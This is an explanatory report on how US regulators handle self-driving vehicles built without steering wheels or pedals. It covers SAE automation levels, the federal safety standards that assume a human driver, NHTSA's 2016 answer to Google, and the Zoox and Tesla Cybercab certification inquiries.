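# Regulating the removal of manual controls from autonomous vehicles

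## What manual controls are for, and which vehicles leave them out

Manual controls are the parts of a car that a person inside uses to drive it, chiefly the steering wheel, the brake and accelerator pedals and the gear selector. Lawmakers and engineers long assumed that every car would have them, because nobody could drive a car without them. Several companies now run taxi services in cars that software drives for the whole trip, and some of those cars have no manual controls. Regulators now have to decide whether the law should still require manual controls in cars that software drives.

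Amazon-owned Zoox has a boxy electric robotaxi with four inward-facing seats, as Funk reported in *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and about 1,000 were on the streets of Austin, Texas, in September 2026, according to ABC News' *Feds launch probe into Tesla's deployment of Cybercab vehicles* (2026). The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes and enforces federal vehicle safety standards, has exempted Zoox from some of those standards and is investigating Tesla's claim that the Cybercab meets them.

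### Who is driving at each level

Whether a person in the car needs controls depends on how much of the driving the software does and, above all, on who deals with its failures. The usual scale for this comes from SAE International, an association of engineers that publishes standards for the vehicle industry. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) divides driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The scale is voluntary and imposes no requirements, but regulators rely on it. When NHTSA (2025) gave Zoox permission for a demonstration programme, it adopted SAE's definitions for the main terms of its letter.

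The SAE levels describe who performs the driving task, which is the moment-to-moment work of steering, changing speed, watching the road, responding to what appears on it, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The task does not include choosing a destination. Levels apply to individual features, so one car can have a Level 2 feature for the motorway and a Level 4 feature that parks it.

At Level 2 the software steers and controls speed together, for example by keeping the car in its lane and at a set distance behind the car in front. It recognises only some of what happens on the road, so a driver must supervise it constantly and correct it immediately. The plain-language guide *Driving Automation Definitions* says that a person who has to pay attention is still driving. Without a wheel and pedals, that person could not correct a mistake even if they saw it coming.

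At Level 3 the software does the whole driving task, though only in certain conditions, and the person may look away. SAE International calls the hardware and software that can do this, at Level 3 and above, an automated driving system (ADS). A Level 3 ADS might drive through a motorway traffic jam, meet a crash scene it cannot get past and alert the person in the driver's seat, who then steers around the wreckage. The ADS keeps driving for at least several seconds after the alert to give the person time to respond. SAE also expects the person to notice some failures without an alert, such as a burst tyre that drags the car to one side. A Level 3 car needs manual controls because the person could not take over without them.

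At Level 4 the ADS also stops the car by itself if a computer breaks down or conditions go beyond what the ADS can manage, so nobody aboard has to respond or even be awake. At Level 5 the ADS can drive on any road and in any weather that a typically skilled human driver could handle, rather than only in certain conditions. At both levels the people in the car are passengers. The robotaxis now in service are Level 4 because they operate only in set areas.

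The case for removing manual controls therefore starts at Level 4, the lowest level at which the design gives no job to a person in the car. But a private car with a Level 4 motorway feature still needs a wheel, since its owner has to drive to and from the motorway. Removal makes sense only where the ADS covers complete trips. SAE International does allow for one unusual Level 3 vehicle with no driver on board, in which a person on standby elsewhere drives it with remote controls over a wireless link when the ADS needs help.

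A level is also a weaker assurance than it may seem. According to SAE International, no set of tests can conclusively establish a feature's level. The maker assigns it based on what the feature is meant to do, so poor performance does not lower a Level 4 feature to Level 3. A regulator can learn from the Level 4 label that the maker intends the feature to work without a person taking over, but needs road records and tests to judge how often it does.

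### When the software cannot go on

A Level 4 vehicle can drive itself only within its operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its maker has designed the ADS to drive. One of SAE's examples is a truck that carries parts from a port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, only by day and on specified roads. A regulator can add further limits. In its 2025 letter, NHTSA limited Zoox's vehicles to 25 miles per hour in San Francisco and 45 in Clark County, Nevada, and barred them from operating in heavy rain or in winds above 25 miles per hour.

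Fallback is the response when the ADS cannot continue as normal, because something has failed or the car is about to leave its ODD. For example, a robotaxi that loses one of its computers may switch to a backup so it can pull over. A Level 4 fallback ends in a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The robotaxi could, for instance, stop on the hard shoulder with its hazard lights flashing.

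A vehicle in a "minimal risk condition" can still be in danger. Where a road has no shoulder, a stop in the lane can qualify, and a car standing in a traffic lane endangers its riders and holds up everyone behind it. NHTSA therefore required Zoox to report each case in which a vehicle stood in a travel lane for more than two minutes and could not proceed without outside help. In rarer cases the automated driving system (ADS) fails completely, for instance because the main power supply and then the backup have failed. SAE International classes any automatic stop that follows as a "failure mitigation strategy", which is a vehicle function and not part of Level 4 automation. In such a case, a rider with a working brake pedal could still brake.

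People outside the car can also help, in two ways that news reports often confuse. In remote assistance, a distant person gives the ADS information or advice while the ADS keeps driving. For example, if a robotaxi stops for a large object in its lane, the assistant can look through the car's cameras, see that the object is an empty bag, and tell the ADS that it may drive over the bag. In remote driving, a distant person steers and brakes in real time, for example to bring a broken-down delivery vehicle back to its yard by wireless link. SAE does not count remote driving as automation, because a human is driving.

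A remote assistant is a poor substitute for a driver who is ready to brake. Assistance mostly begins after the ADS has met a situation it cannot manage, and the ADS may not request help if it doesn't detect its own mistake. NHTSA went somewhat further with Zoox, requiring a trained assistant to be on duty at all times, attentive and ready to make any vehicle stop or pull over. The agency allowed remote driving only for recovering or repositioning a vehicle and for other short field operations.

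A vehicle without a steering wheel can still have a manual control for riders. SAE International describes an emergency stop lever for vehicles that no passenger can drive. When a rider pulls it to request a stop, the ADS stops the vehicle on the shoulder if one is available and otherwise in the vehicle's path. A rider who sees smoke or feels ill can use the lever to end the trip, but not to steer.

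### Converted cars and purpose-built vehicles

Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the American robotaxi business, has relied mainly on Jaguar I-Paces to which it has added sensors and computers. These cars keep the ordinary model's steering wheel and pedals. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) estimated the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October. In August, Waymo opened a newer van, the Ojai, to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles (Washenko, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*, 2026). The fleet then included only about 300 Ojais, according to *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), so most of its vehicles were still Jaguars.

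The Zoox robotaxi and the Cybercab are purpose-built vehicles, designed from the start to be driven only by an ADS. On an ordinary trip, the ADS does all the driving in both converted and purpose-built vehicles, but federal law treats the two differently. NHTSA explained in *Removing Regulatory Barriers for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2019) that its safety standards neither cover the self-driving ability of an ADS nor forbid makers from installing one. An ADS causes no certification problem if the vehicle keeps manual controls and conventional seating and otherwise meets the standards. The legal difficulty comes from leaving out that equipment, even though riders would not use the controls.

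Makers that leave out manual controls expect to save money and, most visibly, to gain cabin space. Without a driver's position, the seats can face each other and riders can use the whole floor. Fleet owners also avoid paying for a steering column, pedals and driver's instruments in every vehicle that they would never use. These savings grow with volume, and Amazon hopes eventually to build as many as 10,000 Zoox vehicles a year, Funk reported. NHTSA accepted a version of this argument in 2019, when it wrote that for vehicles no human will ever drive, mandatory controls bring "unnecessary design restrictions and regulatory expense."

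A vehicle without a driver's seat also needs no fixed front. Zoox's vehicle can travel in either direction, so it can leave a narrow street or a kerbside space without turning round. Space, cost and two-way travel are commercial reasons for leaving out manual controls, but they do not show that the vehicle is as safe as one with controls.

The makers' only safety reason for leaving out manual controls is that riders might tamper with them. A drunk passenger or a curious child who seizes the wheel at speed could cause a crash that the ADS would have avoided. SAE International notes that a maker may design a Level 4 or 5 ADS to refuse a takeover in order to reduce crash risk. Even in a car that a human can also drive, the ADS may delay the handover, for example until the car has finished a tight bend. But a maker can also prevent tampering by disabling the controls during normal running, and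 SAE's category of vehicles dedicated to an ADS includes vehicles with controls disabled in this way. Tampering is therefore a weaker reason to remove the controls than to keep riders from working them.

Removing manual controls also takes away a simple way to move a stopped vehicle. When a converted car stops in front of a fire station, a company employee, or in some cases a police officer, can get in and drive it away. A purpose-built vehicle without manual controls needs another method. NHTSA required Zoox to have field staff available at all times to go to any of its vehicles, take control by some means, and move it to a safe place.

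### Who approves the vehicle, and who approves the driving

A maker that wants to sell a car without controls faces one of two legal systems. The United States uses self-certification, in which the maker declares that the vehicle meets every applicable Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) and no authority approves a new model before sale. NHTSA writes these numbered standards and tests vehicles itself to check compliance. As NHTSA explained in 2019, the maker does not have to run the agency's own test procedures, but it must exercise reasonable care and may not certify a vehicle if it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in a material respect. By statute, each standard must be objective, so that identical tests in identical conditions give identical results. This is easier to achieve when testing stopping distance than when testing judgement about traffic.

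The European Union, Japan and many other countries use type approval. In the EU, a maker submits a new vehicle type to a national approval authority, and a designated technical service tests samples or witnesses the maker's tests. If the authority is satisfied, it approves the type, and the other member states accept that approval. The maker then issues a certificate with each car confirming that it matches the approved type. The authority can approve a vehicle with no brake pedal only if the rules provide a way to do so.

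The systems differ mainly in when a disagreement between the authority and the maker comes to light. Under type approval, they have to settle it before the first sale. Under self-certification, a maker can act on its own reading of the standards and defend that reading later. Tesla did this with the Cybercab, and *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company's public reply to NHTSA's 21 questions contained no information. Self-certification lets a new design reach the road sooner, but the public may be riding in the vehicle while the agency is still working out whether the maker was right.

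A robotaxi needs more than federal approval or an exemption to enter service. In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicle design and equipment, while the states license drivers, register vehicles, write traffic law and set the terms on which companies may carry passengers. Zoox's exemption removed the federal bar to charging fares, but the company still needed state and local approval before it could charge them, according to a July 2026 Reuters report in the insurance journal Carrier Management.

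An ADS falls on both sides of this division because it is equipment, which the federal government regulates, and it does the work of a driver, whom the states would normally examine and license. NHTSA's Administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters that he expected the first federal safety standards for ADSs by the end of the Trump administration. Until those standards exist, federal regulators mostly act on driving software after a problem has appeared. In July 2026 NHTSA wrote to developers about driverless vehicles that obstructed emergency crews, and Zoox then recalled its fleet of 105 vehicles to update software that might not detect heavy smoke.

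## How US safety standards assume a human driver

More than 60 federal safety standards apply to cars, but none yet covers how well an ADS drives. NHTSA acknowledged in 2018 that it had written almost all of them before self-driving cars became practicable. Many assume that a person will drive from the left front seat, with the controls in reach and the warning lights in view. They also assume that somebody is on board, which may not be true of a delivery vehicle.

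Much of the difficulty comes from the federal definition of the driver as the person seated "immediately behind the steering control system". NHTSA (2016) had to examine this phrase when Google asked how the law applied to a car without a steering wheel, where nobody fits the definition. When a standard requires a light that the driver can see or a switch that the driver can reach, the manufacturer has to work out who counts as the driver and whether the requirement applies at all.

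### What the standards demand

Standards numbered in the 100s cover crash prevention, including brakes and lamps, and those in the 200s cover protecting people during a crash. A standard can obstruct a car without manual controls by requiring a particular control, or a display or clear view for the driver. It can also set a test that nobody can run without a manual control or driver's seat, even if the standard does not require the car to have them.

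| Standard | What it demands | Purpose | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101, controls and displays | Controls that a belted driver can reach; warning lights and indicators that the driver can see | Lets the driver work the car and notice faults | Control, display |
| 102, transmission | Gear positions, and the gear selected, in the driver's view | Prevents shifting errors and unintended acceleration | Display |
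| 103, defrosting | A system that clears frost and fog from the windscreen | Keeps the driver's forward view clear | View |
| 104, wiping and washing | Powered wipers and a washer | Keeps the driver's forward view clear | View |
| 108, lamps | Turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns and also by a manual control; a headlamp beam switch for the driver's hand or foot | Makes the car visible and its signals reliable | Control, test |
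| 111, rear visibility | Mirrors and a rear-view image for the driver | Shows the driver what is beside and behind the car | View, test |
| 114, theft and rollaway | Brake applied before the car can leave "park" | Stops parked cars from rolling away | Control, test |
| 126, stability control | A system that passes a test in which a machine turns the steering wheel | Reduces skids and rollovers | Test |
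| 135, brakes | Service brakes worked by foot; a parking brake worked by hand or foot | Ensures safe braking in normal and emergency driving | Control, display |
| 138, tyre pressure | A low-pressure warning in the driver's view, tested on a public-road drive | Warns of soft tyres | Display, test |
| 201, interior impact | Protection against striking the interior, with roof pillars defined by their position relative to the driver's seat | Reduces injuries inside the car | Test |
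| 205, glazing | Window glass of set strength and transparency | Limits injuries from glass and preserves the driver's view | View |
| 208, occupant protection | Crash protection, including a belt warning at the driver's seat | Reduces deaths and injuries in a crash | Display |

FMVSS 135 contains the most explicit requirement for a manual control. The service brakes, which slow a moving car, "shall be activated by means of a foot control". In its 2019 notice, NHTSA gave three reasons for this rule. A pedal lets the driver slow down while keeping the best possible control of the steering, and drivers always know where to find it. A driver can also press harder with a foot than with a hand, but this matters much less now that nearly all new cars have power brakes. None of these reasons applies to an ADS. However, NHTSA added that it would have to consider the expectation that a human driver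 will reliably brake for obstacles, since removing the pedal also removes that person's means of braking.

FMVSS 126, the standard for electronic stability control, does not require a steering wheel, but a manufacturer can hardly certify a car to it without one. Electronic stability control helps keep a car on course when it starts to skid. To test it, NHTSA mounts a machine on the steering wheel that turns it by set amounts at set rates. Without a steering wheel, the agency cannot run the test and the manufacturer cannot know how the agency would judge the car. The rule's purpose does not depend on a steering wheel, so NHTSA suggested measuring the turn elsewhere in the steering system, for instance as the angle of the front road wheels.

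The display rules are easier to remove. In *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026), the agency explained that the gear display keeps drivers from choosing the wrong gear or mistaking the one they are in. An ADS selects the gear itself and already has that information. According to NHTSA (2026), the rules on defrosters and wipers assume that a person needs an unobstructed view through the windscreen. The defroster rule uses a 1960s industry test that chills the windscreen to about minus 18 degrees Celsius and measures how much of it clears after 20 and 40 minutes. An ADS monitors the road with its own sensors, so a frosted windscreen need not impair its driving.

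Mirrors are a harder case because passengers also use them. NHTSA pointed out in 2019 that riders in a parked car check the outside mirrors to see whether they can safely open the door. A rule written only for the driver's benefit may therefore protect passengers too, so regulators have to look for such uses before deleting it for driverless cars.

The crash-protection standards matter to riders whoever is driving. In 2022 NHTSA updated 13 of them for vehicles with an automated driving system, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The update did not cover every design. In August 2025 Zoox applied for an exemption from parts of eight standards, according to a Federal Register notice (2026). Five were crash-avoidance standards (103, 104, 108, 111 and 135) and three were crash-protection standards (201, 205 and 208).

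NHTSA warned in 2018 that the existing crash tests and dummies might not work for unusual seating, so some of Zoox's trouble with the crash-protection rules may come from its inward-facing seats rather than its missing controls. The company sought no exemption from Standards 101, 102 or 126, so it evidently thought it needed none.

Of the steering wheel, accelerator pedal and brake pedal, US safety standards require only the brake pedal. In its letter to Google, NHTSA agreed that no FMVSS expressly requires a steering wheel. The agency has also confirmed that none requires an accelerator pedal, according to Commercial Carrier Journal's *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement*. FMVSS 124 requires the throttle to return to idle when the driver releases the accelerator control, but it does not require a pedal. Omitting the steering wheel still causes legal trouble because FMVSS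 108 and 126 refer to one.

### Google asks who the driver is

Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, brought NHTSA the question of who counts as the driver. It had shown a prototype at its California campus in May 2015, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Who's the driver of that Google car?* (2016). On 12 November that year the head of the project, Chris Urmson, wrote to ask how the company could certify a car with no steering wheel, accelerator pedal or brake pedal. Google argued that leaving out the controls was safer because riders who could steer, brake or signal might override better decisions by the ADS.

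NHTSA had already begun to look for such conflicts. In August 2015 it commissioned the Volpe Center, the Department of Transportation's research centre, to review the standards, and Volpe published its preliminary report in March 2016. Volpe's researchers first searched for every explicit or implied reference to a human driver, then checked the standards against 13 imagined vehicles, from cars with limited automation to driverless ones with novel cabins.

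Automation itself caused few problems. Volpe found possible problems with only two standards, 114 and 135, for a highly automated car of conventional design. For fully self-driving vehicles without driver controls or with a novel design, the number rose to 32 of the 63 standards then in force.

The figure of 32 is a poor guide to how much any one manufacturer must overcome. Volpe chose to make its list as inclusive as possible. The list, which NHTSA reprinted in 2018, includes brake rules for motorcycles and for vehicles with air brakes, so no single vehicle would face all 32. It also counts a passing mention of the driver's seat the same as a requirement for a brake pedal.

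In its reply to Google on 4 February 2016, NHTSA treated the ADS as the driver. It reasoned that if no occupant can drive the car, the driver is "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving". Google had proposed this reading and two others. One was to treat the word "driver" as meaningless in a car without one, and the provisions that use it as inapplicable. The other, for some provisions, was to treat whoever sat in the left front seat as the driver, even though that person could not drive the car.

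NHTSA's interpretation gave Google less than the headlines suggested. Because the agency named the automated driving system (ADS) as the driver, the requirements that mention a driver stayed in force, and Google had to show that the ADS met them. If NHTSA had called the word "driver" meaningless, those requirements would no longer have applied. According to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Rules Key to Driverless Car Future* (2016), Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx called the interpretation significant but said that makers still had to prove their vehicles met the standards. Some makers have since returned to arguing that such requirements do not apply.

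Google got usable answers mostly on small points. FMVSS 207 requires a seat for the driver, and NHTSA agreed that a computer does not need one. Where a standard used the driver's seat or the driver's side to identify a door, a roof pillar or the place for a tyre-information placard, Google could use the left side of the car. It could also meet the rule on worn brake linings by providing a way to inspect them from outside, which the rule allows instead of a warning to the driver.

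For a larger group of provisions, NHTSA accepted the ADS as the driver but would not treat the car as compliant. Under FMVSS 101, for example, warning lights had to be "visible to" the ADS, and the agency had no way to check whether a computer could see a light. FMVSS 111 posed a greater problem because its tests measure the view from the position of the driver's eyes, which an ADS does not have. NHTSA said it would need new performance criteria and test procedures before it could accept that Google met these provisions.

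### Why the brake pedal could not be interpreted away

Google's request on the foot-brake rule failed at an earlier stage, because of the rule's wording. NHTSA was willing to treat the ADS as the driver for FMVSS 135 as well, and it understood Google's claim that the ADS could apply the brakes electronically and meet every stopping requirement. But the text specifies a foot control. The car would not have one, and the ADS has no foot. NHTSA wrote that an agency may use an interpretation to explain what a rule means, but not to contradict clear language or make a substantive change. Changing the wording would require NHTSA to propose an amendment and consider public comments.

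FMVSS 114 requires the brake "to be depressed" before the car can leave "park". Like the brake standard, it assumes that a person is pressing a pedal, but unlike that standard, it does not mention a foot. NHTSA agreed that this wording does not necessarily call for a human foot, so an ADS might satisfy it in principle, although the agency still wanted to know how the ADS would apply the brake.

The lamp standard posed the same problem for Google. Google's turn signals would cancel according to the position of the steering rack, the part that turns the front wheels. NHTSA thought it would have intended to allow this if cars without steering wheels had existed when it wrote the rule. But the rule also requires a manual way to cancel the signal, and the headlamp rule requires a switch that the driver operates by hand or foot. NHTSA could not remove either requirement by interpreting the text.

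The agency suggested that Google apply for exemptions while it considered new rules. In a footnote, it also suggested that Google might reconsider its view that nobody would ever need the pedal and that leaving it out carried no risk.

NHTSA's insistence on a test procedure is more open to argument than its reading of "foot control". Manufacturers do not have to use the agency's tests, so it seems odd that a manufacturer who can show by other means that a car meets a requirement cannot certify it if the agency has no test of its own. NHTSA answered that it enforces the standards by testing, so without a test it could not check a manufacturer's certification. In 2018 the agency said more bluntly that a manufacturer "cannot validly certify" to a provision that lacks a suitable test, and then asked whether the public agreed.

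### Adapting requirements or dropping them

That question was one of 22 in a request for comment that NHTSA published in January 2018. The agency also asked whether some requirements should apply at all to cars without manual controls, an issue the Google letter had mostly left aside. It asked whether riders who cannot drive need to see warning lights, whether the ADS needs the same information instead (about a soft tyre, for instance), and whether an emergency stop button would change the answer. A passenger who sees a brake warning before setting off can decide not to ride. In a car with a stop button, the warning could also help them decide when to press it.

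NHTSA received about 100 sets of comments and followed in May 2019 with an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, an early step in which an agency sets out options without yet proposing a rule. The notice covered only crash-avoidance standards for vehicles with ordinary seating. It left out two-way vehicles and those with campfire-style seating, and Zoox's design has both features.

NHTSA described four options for a control that a standard requires by name. If every vehicle needs the control for safety, the agency would keep the requirement for all, even if some cars then carried redundant equipment. If no vehicle needs it any longer, the agency could remove or modify the rule. If only conventional vehicles need it, the agency could exempt cars without manual controls. If those cars still need the control's function but not a human-operated way to perform it, the agency could require something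 different, such as a control that the ADS operates. The choice between the last two options matters for brakes, because simply exempting these cars from the pedal rule would not specify how anyone could command them to stop for a test.

Even if a standard no longer refers to a manual control, NHTSA still needs a way to drive the car through its tests. It buys ordinary cars from dealers, and a tester then drives them or fits them with a machine that does. A car with no wheel or pedals might not be able to leave the delivery truck without help. The notice listed six possible methods for testing such cars.

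The most realistic test method is to let the ADS drive as it would for a customer, with a tester entering a destination and watching what happens. This could suit the tyre-pressure standard, whose test is largely a drive on public roads. It would not work for a manoeuvre outside the vehicle's ODD, and a robotaxi whose ODD covers only a few city districts may be unable to drive on a test track at all.

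Makers could instead install a library of test programs for the tester to run. General Motors and the parts supplier ZF thought this approach might work. Mercedes and the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, a trade group, warned that a hidden test mode could give hackers a way in, and that a low-speed vehicle might be unable to perform the faster manoeuvres. NHTSA had raised the risk of makers gaming the tests in 2018. If a maker knew where dummy pedestrians would appear, it could program the car to stop there without detecting anything. The risk is smaller in a braking test, which measures how well the hardware stops the car, than in a test of what the ADS perceives.

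A tester could also steer and brake through an external controller, so the ADS would make no driving decisions. The other three methods were computer simulation, technical documents from the manufacturer, and tests on a surrogate vehicle with human controls. Their shared weakness is that the agency would not test the actual vehicle. NHTSA asked how it could be sure that a surrogate behaved like the real vehicle. It also asked what a simulation would save if the agency had to run real tests to validate it.

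Commenters disagreed most sharply over what NHTSA should do first. Vehicle makers and technology companies wanted it to use interpretations and exemptions in the near term instead of waiting for new rules, and many asked it to delete the reference to a foot control. Some safety advocates wanted standards for the ADS itself before the agency removed any existing requirements. Some commenters asked NHTSA to examine the risks of removing brake controls and to consider every hazard that each standard reduces. Commenters also disagreed about which standards should still apply to cars without manual controls.

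A required brake pedal guarantees that somebody in the car can brake if the software fails, so the advocates' argument does not depend on the pedal being useful to an ADS. The requirement neither tests nor improves the software's driving, but in 2019 no federal standard for driving software existed to take its place. NHTSA agreed that ADSs needed more research but limited its notice to amending the existing standards so that they could safely admit these vehicles. NHTSA (2026) did not publish a proposal to change the brake standard until 26 June 2026, more than ten years after its letter to Google.

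## Self-certification: Zoox in 2022 and Tesla in 2026

Zoox and Tesla both put cars without a brake pedal on American roads while federal rules still required a foot control. Neither asked permission, because each company certified its own car as meeting every applicable standard. NHTSA investigated both. Zoox gave up its claim of compliance in 2025 and took an exemption, while Tesla was still defending its claim in November 2026.

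### How a maker certifies a car without controls

A manufacturer certifies a car by attaching a label to it and does not have to send NHTSA any test reports, as Zoox (2022) pointed out in a sworn reply to the agency. But federal law forbids anyone to sell a new vehicle, or put it into interstate commerce, unless it carries a certificate and complies with all applicable standards. Zoox attached the label to its robotaxis on 30 June 2022, although it planned to keep them and had no dealer to certify them to.

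NHTSA does not decide in advance which standards are "applicable" to a new design, so the maker decides. Zoox began by choosing passenger car as the legal class for its robotaxi, though it could have chosen multipurpose passenger vehicle. It then listed the standards for passenger cars and checked whether each requirement applied to its design.

Most of Zoox's testing was conventional. The company used NHTSA's published methods unchanged for 20 standards and with minor adjustments for four. For three more, it wrote its own procedures for applying the controls but kept the rest of the test unchanged. It hired many of the test laboratories that NHTSA uses. The dispute therefore concerned a small number of provisions, mainly those that mention a driver or a driver's equipment.

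### The argument for certifying

Zoox's reply is still the fullest public statement of the case, since Tesla has not published its own. The legal part runs roughly as follows:

1. Congress defined a safety standard as a minimum standard of performance, so a standard should set out what a vehicle must achieve and leave the design to the maker.
2. Each standard must meet a safety need and be reasonable and appropriate for the type of vehicle it covers.
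3. Some standards, or parts of them, do not apply to every design, and the maker has to work out which ones apply to its own.
4. If a provision seems to demand a driver's control, the maker can consider the hazard behind it and how NHTSA has treated earlier inventions.
5. The maker may rely on its own tests, simulation or engineering analysis, provided it takes reasonable care.

On this reasoning, a maker could certify a car that stops as quickly as the brake standard demands even though nobody presses a pedal. The public copy of Zoox's reply omits its answers on individual standards, so it does not show whether Zoox called the foot-control rule inapplicable or claimed to satisfy it by other means. A maker who calls the wiper rule inapplicable argues that it has no purpose in a car where nobody needs to see through the windscreen, whereas one who claims to satisfy the brake rule accepts that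 it applies and argues that an electronic command can replace pressure from a foot.

The best support for Zoox's reading comes from NHTSA's own letters. In 1999 a manufacturer asked about a hybrid car whose engine shut down and restarted by itself. Read literally, the transmission standard prohibited this because it barred the starter from working while the car was in gear. NHTSA decided that the standard only barred the driver from operating the starter in gear. It said it would update the wording later and use this reading until then. In 1997 the agency had also read the anti-theft standard broadly enough to cover electronic key cards. In January 2016 it told BMW that the vehicle itself could apply the brake where the rollaway standard requires the service brake "to be depressed".

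In a December 2020 notice, which Zoox quoted at length, NHTSA had also softened its 2018 position on vehicles whose design rules out an official test. A manufacturer acting in good faith and with reasonable care may still certify such a vehicle, which helps with the stability-control standard.

### Why the foot-control rule is harder to get around

The 2020 notice also contained the main objection to Zoox's position, which was that the maker of a vehicle without a brake pedal could not certify to the foot-control provision of FMVSS 135. The notice gave makers more freedom in how they show that a car meets a requirement, but it did not change the requirement. Zoox disagreed with NHTSA in a public comment filed in January 2021. In its September 2022 *Special Order Directed to Zoox, Inc*, NHTSA asked how that disagreement had affected the certificate.

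Earlier interpretations give Zoox little support. The phrase "to be depressed" does not specify who or what must press the control, and the hybrid letter concerned a starter that the rule's drafters had assumed a driver would operate. "Foot control," however, names a specific part. NHTSA told Google in 2016 that it could not remove that requirement by interpretation, and the agency's reading of a rule carries more weight than a manufacturer's. The letters Zoox cited were all NHTSA's replies to companies that had requested an interpretation, whereas Zoox certified its vehicle based on its own generous reading.

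The argument from performance does not show that a car with no pedal meets the rule as written. Congress may well have wanted standards that do not dictate design, and a rule that requires a pedal fits badly with that aim. That is a reason for NHTSA to rewrite the rule, or perhaps for a court to strike it down.

The brake standard is also hard to call inapplicable, because Zoox had classed its robotaxi as a passenger car and the standard covers passenger cars without any exception for those that drive themselves. The company's public statements were less consistent. Asked about wipers on social media, it had written that "Zoox isn't a car so it doesn't have that issue", and NHTSA quoted the remark in its order. The agency also reminded Zoox of its position that a maker must meet every applicable section of a standard, however small. Failing one provision is enough to make the certificate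 wrong, so a maker has to be right about all of them.

The manufacturer's case is stronger for provisions that depend on a driver seeing or reaching something, such as a warning light, because nobody in these cars meets the legal definition of a driver. But in its answer to Google, NHTSA had kept such requirements in force by treating the ADS as the driver.

### Zoox: from certificate to exemption

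Zoox told NHTSA in the spring of 2022 that it would certify its vehicle, and invited the agency to inspect it. In July it announced the certification, which its chief safety innovation officer called a "historic milestone", according to Carscoops. On 6 September NHTSA sent Zoox a Special Order, a formal demand for information that a company must answer under oath. It contained 20 requests.

Some of NHTSA's requests concerned the theory behind Zoox's certification. The agency asked whether the vehicle had a driver and, if so, who or what it was. It also asked whether Zoox believed that any standard stopped applying because there was no human driver or because there were no controls, and whether its certificate depended on that belief. Other requests covered the mirrors, wiping system and turn signals. The vehicle runs in both directions and many requirements differ between front and rear,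 so NHTSA also asked how Zoox had decided which end was the front.

Zoox replied on 7 November 2022, but NHTSA was not satisfied. On 3 March 2023 the agency opened an Audit Query (AQ23001), an inquiry into how a company has met its legal duties, which initially covered a single vehicle. NHTSA (2023) said it would look in particular at how far the certificate depended on "unilaterally developed test procedures" or on decisions that certain standards did not apply.

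The agency inspected two vehicles and sent Zoox its findings in December 2024. They included "apparent noncompliances" with eight safety rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), which disclosed the report's contents in March 2025. Zoox had a small pilot fleet on the roads of California and Nevada by then.

Zoox asked for a demonstration exemption in June 2025, and NHTSA granted it on 4 August and closed the inquiry the same day. As a condition, Zoox had to remove or cover every statement that its vehicles complied with the standards. The closing summary by NHTSA (2025) covers 64 vehicles and records neither a fine nor a recall. The exemption excluded certain 2023 models, which Zoox had already taken off public roads. NHTSA called the company "an outlier in the industry" for certifying its vehicles when it could have applied for an exemption.

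The outcome did not settle whether Zoox or NHTSA was right. NHTSA found apparent noncompliances but never issued a final decision on them, and no court heard the argument. Zoox did withdraw a certificate that it had defended for three years, but NHTSA had just opened its demonstration programme to American-built vehicles, in April 2025. That change gave Zoox an easier way to end the dispute than it would have had in 2022.

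### Tesla certifies the Cybercab

Tesla started making the Cybercab in April 2026 and began carrying passengers in it in Austin on 3 September. It told NHTSA that it had certified the cars to all applicable standards and planned to expand gradually to more vehicles and places. NHTSA opened an Audit Query, AQ26002, the same day and announced it the next. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the inquiry covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and will consider how far Tesla relied on treating standards as "inapplicable" when it certified the cars. *Federal regulators are investigating Musk's new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch* (Condon, 2026) reports that such investigations are unusual, because makers routinely certify new models and regulators look into a certification only when they think it might break the rules. Tesla's shares fell by nearly 6%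 on the day of the announcement.

Tesla has said little about its reasoning. Its engineering chief, Lars Moravy, wrote on X earlier in 2026 that the limit on exempted vehicles would not apply to the Cybercab, but gave no details (Roy, 2026, *Analysis-Musk pushes regulatory limits with Tesla's Cybercab robotaxi service*). On an earnings call, Moravy described "a great relationship" with NHTSA's Administrator and said Tesla had been open with the agency about its plans for years. The electric vehicle news site Electrek wrote that Tesla had simply decided that some standards do not apply to a car without human controls. This explanation comes from Electrek rather than Tesla, but it fits the question NHTSA is asking.

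NHTSA is working on eight rule changes, including ones for brake pedals, wipers, lighting and mirrors, but it said when it announced the inquiry that "existing standards remain in force" until it finishes. The Administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the agency supports automated vehicles and also has to see that companies follow its laws. NHTSA had relaxed its reading of the transmission rule in 1999 while it prepared new wording, but in 2026 it chose to enforce the old wording in the meantime. The planned changes also weaken Tesla's position somewhat, because an agency has less reason to rewrite a provision for driverless cars if the provision never applied to them.

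Outside experts mostly doubt Tesla's position. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told Roy that the Cybercab could not comply with the standards under any reasonable reading of them. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, expected Tesla to try a "creative interpretation" and put large numbers of cars on the road while regulators spent years on the dispute.

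### What NHTSA asked Tesla

NHTSA sent Tesla its own Special Order on 10 September 2026, with 21 requests, and required a responsible company officer to swear that the answers were complete and accurate. Several requests repeat those sent to Zoox. NHTSA asked which requirements Tesla had treated as inapplicable and why, and how the cars complied without an exemption. It also asked for any evidence that the cars fail a standard, including results that Tesla had dismissed as invalid, according to Carscoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal*.

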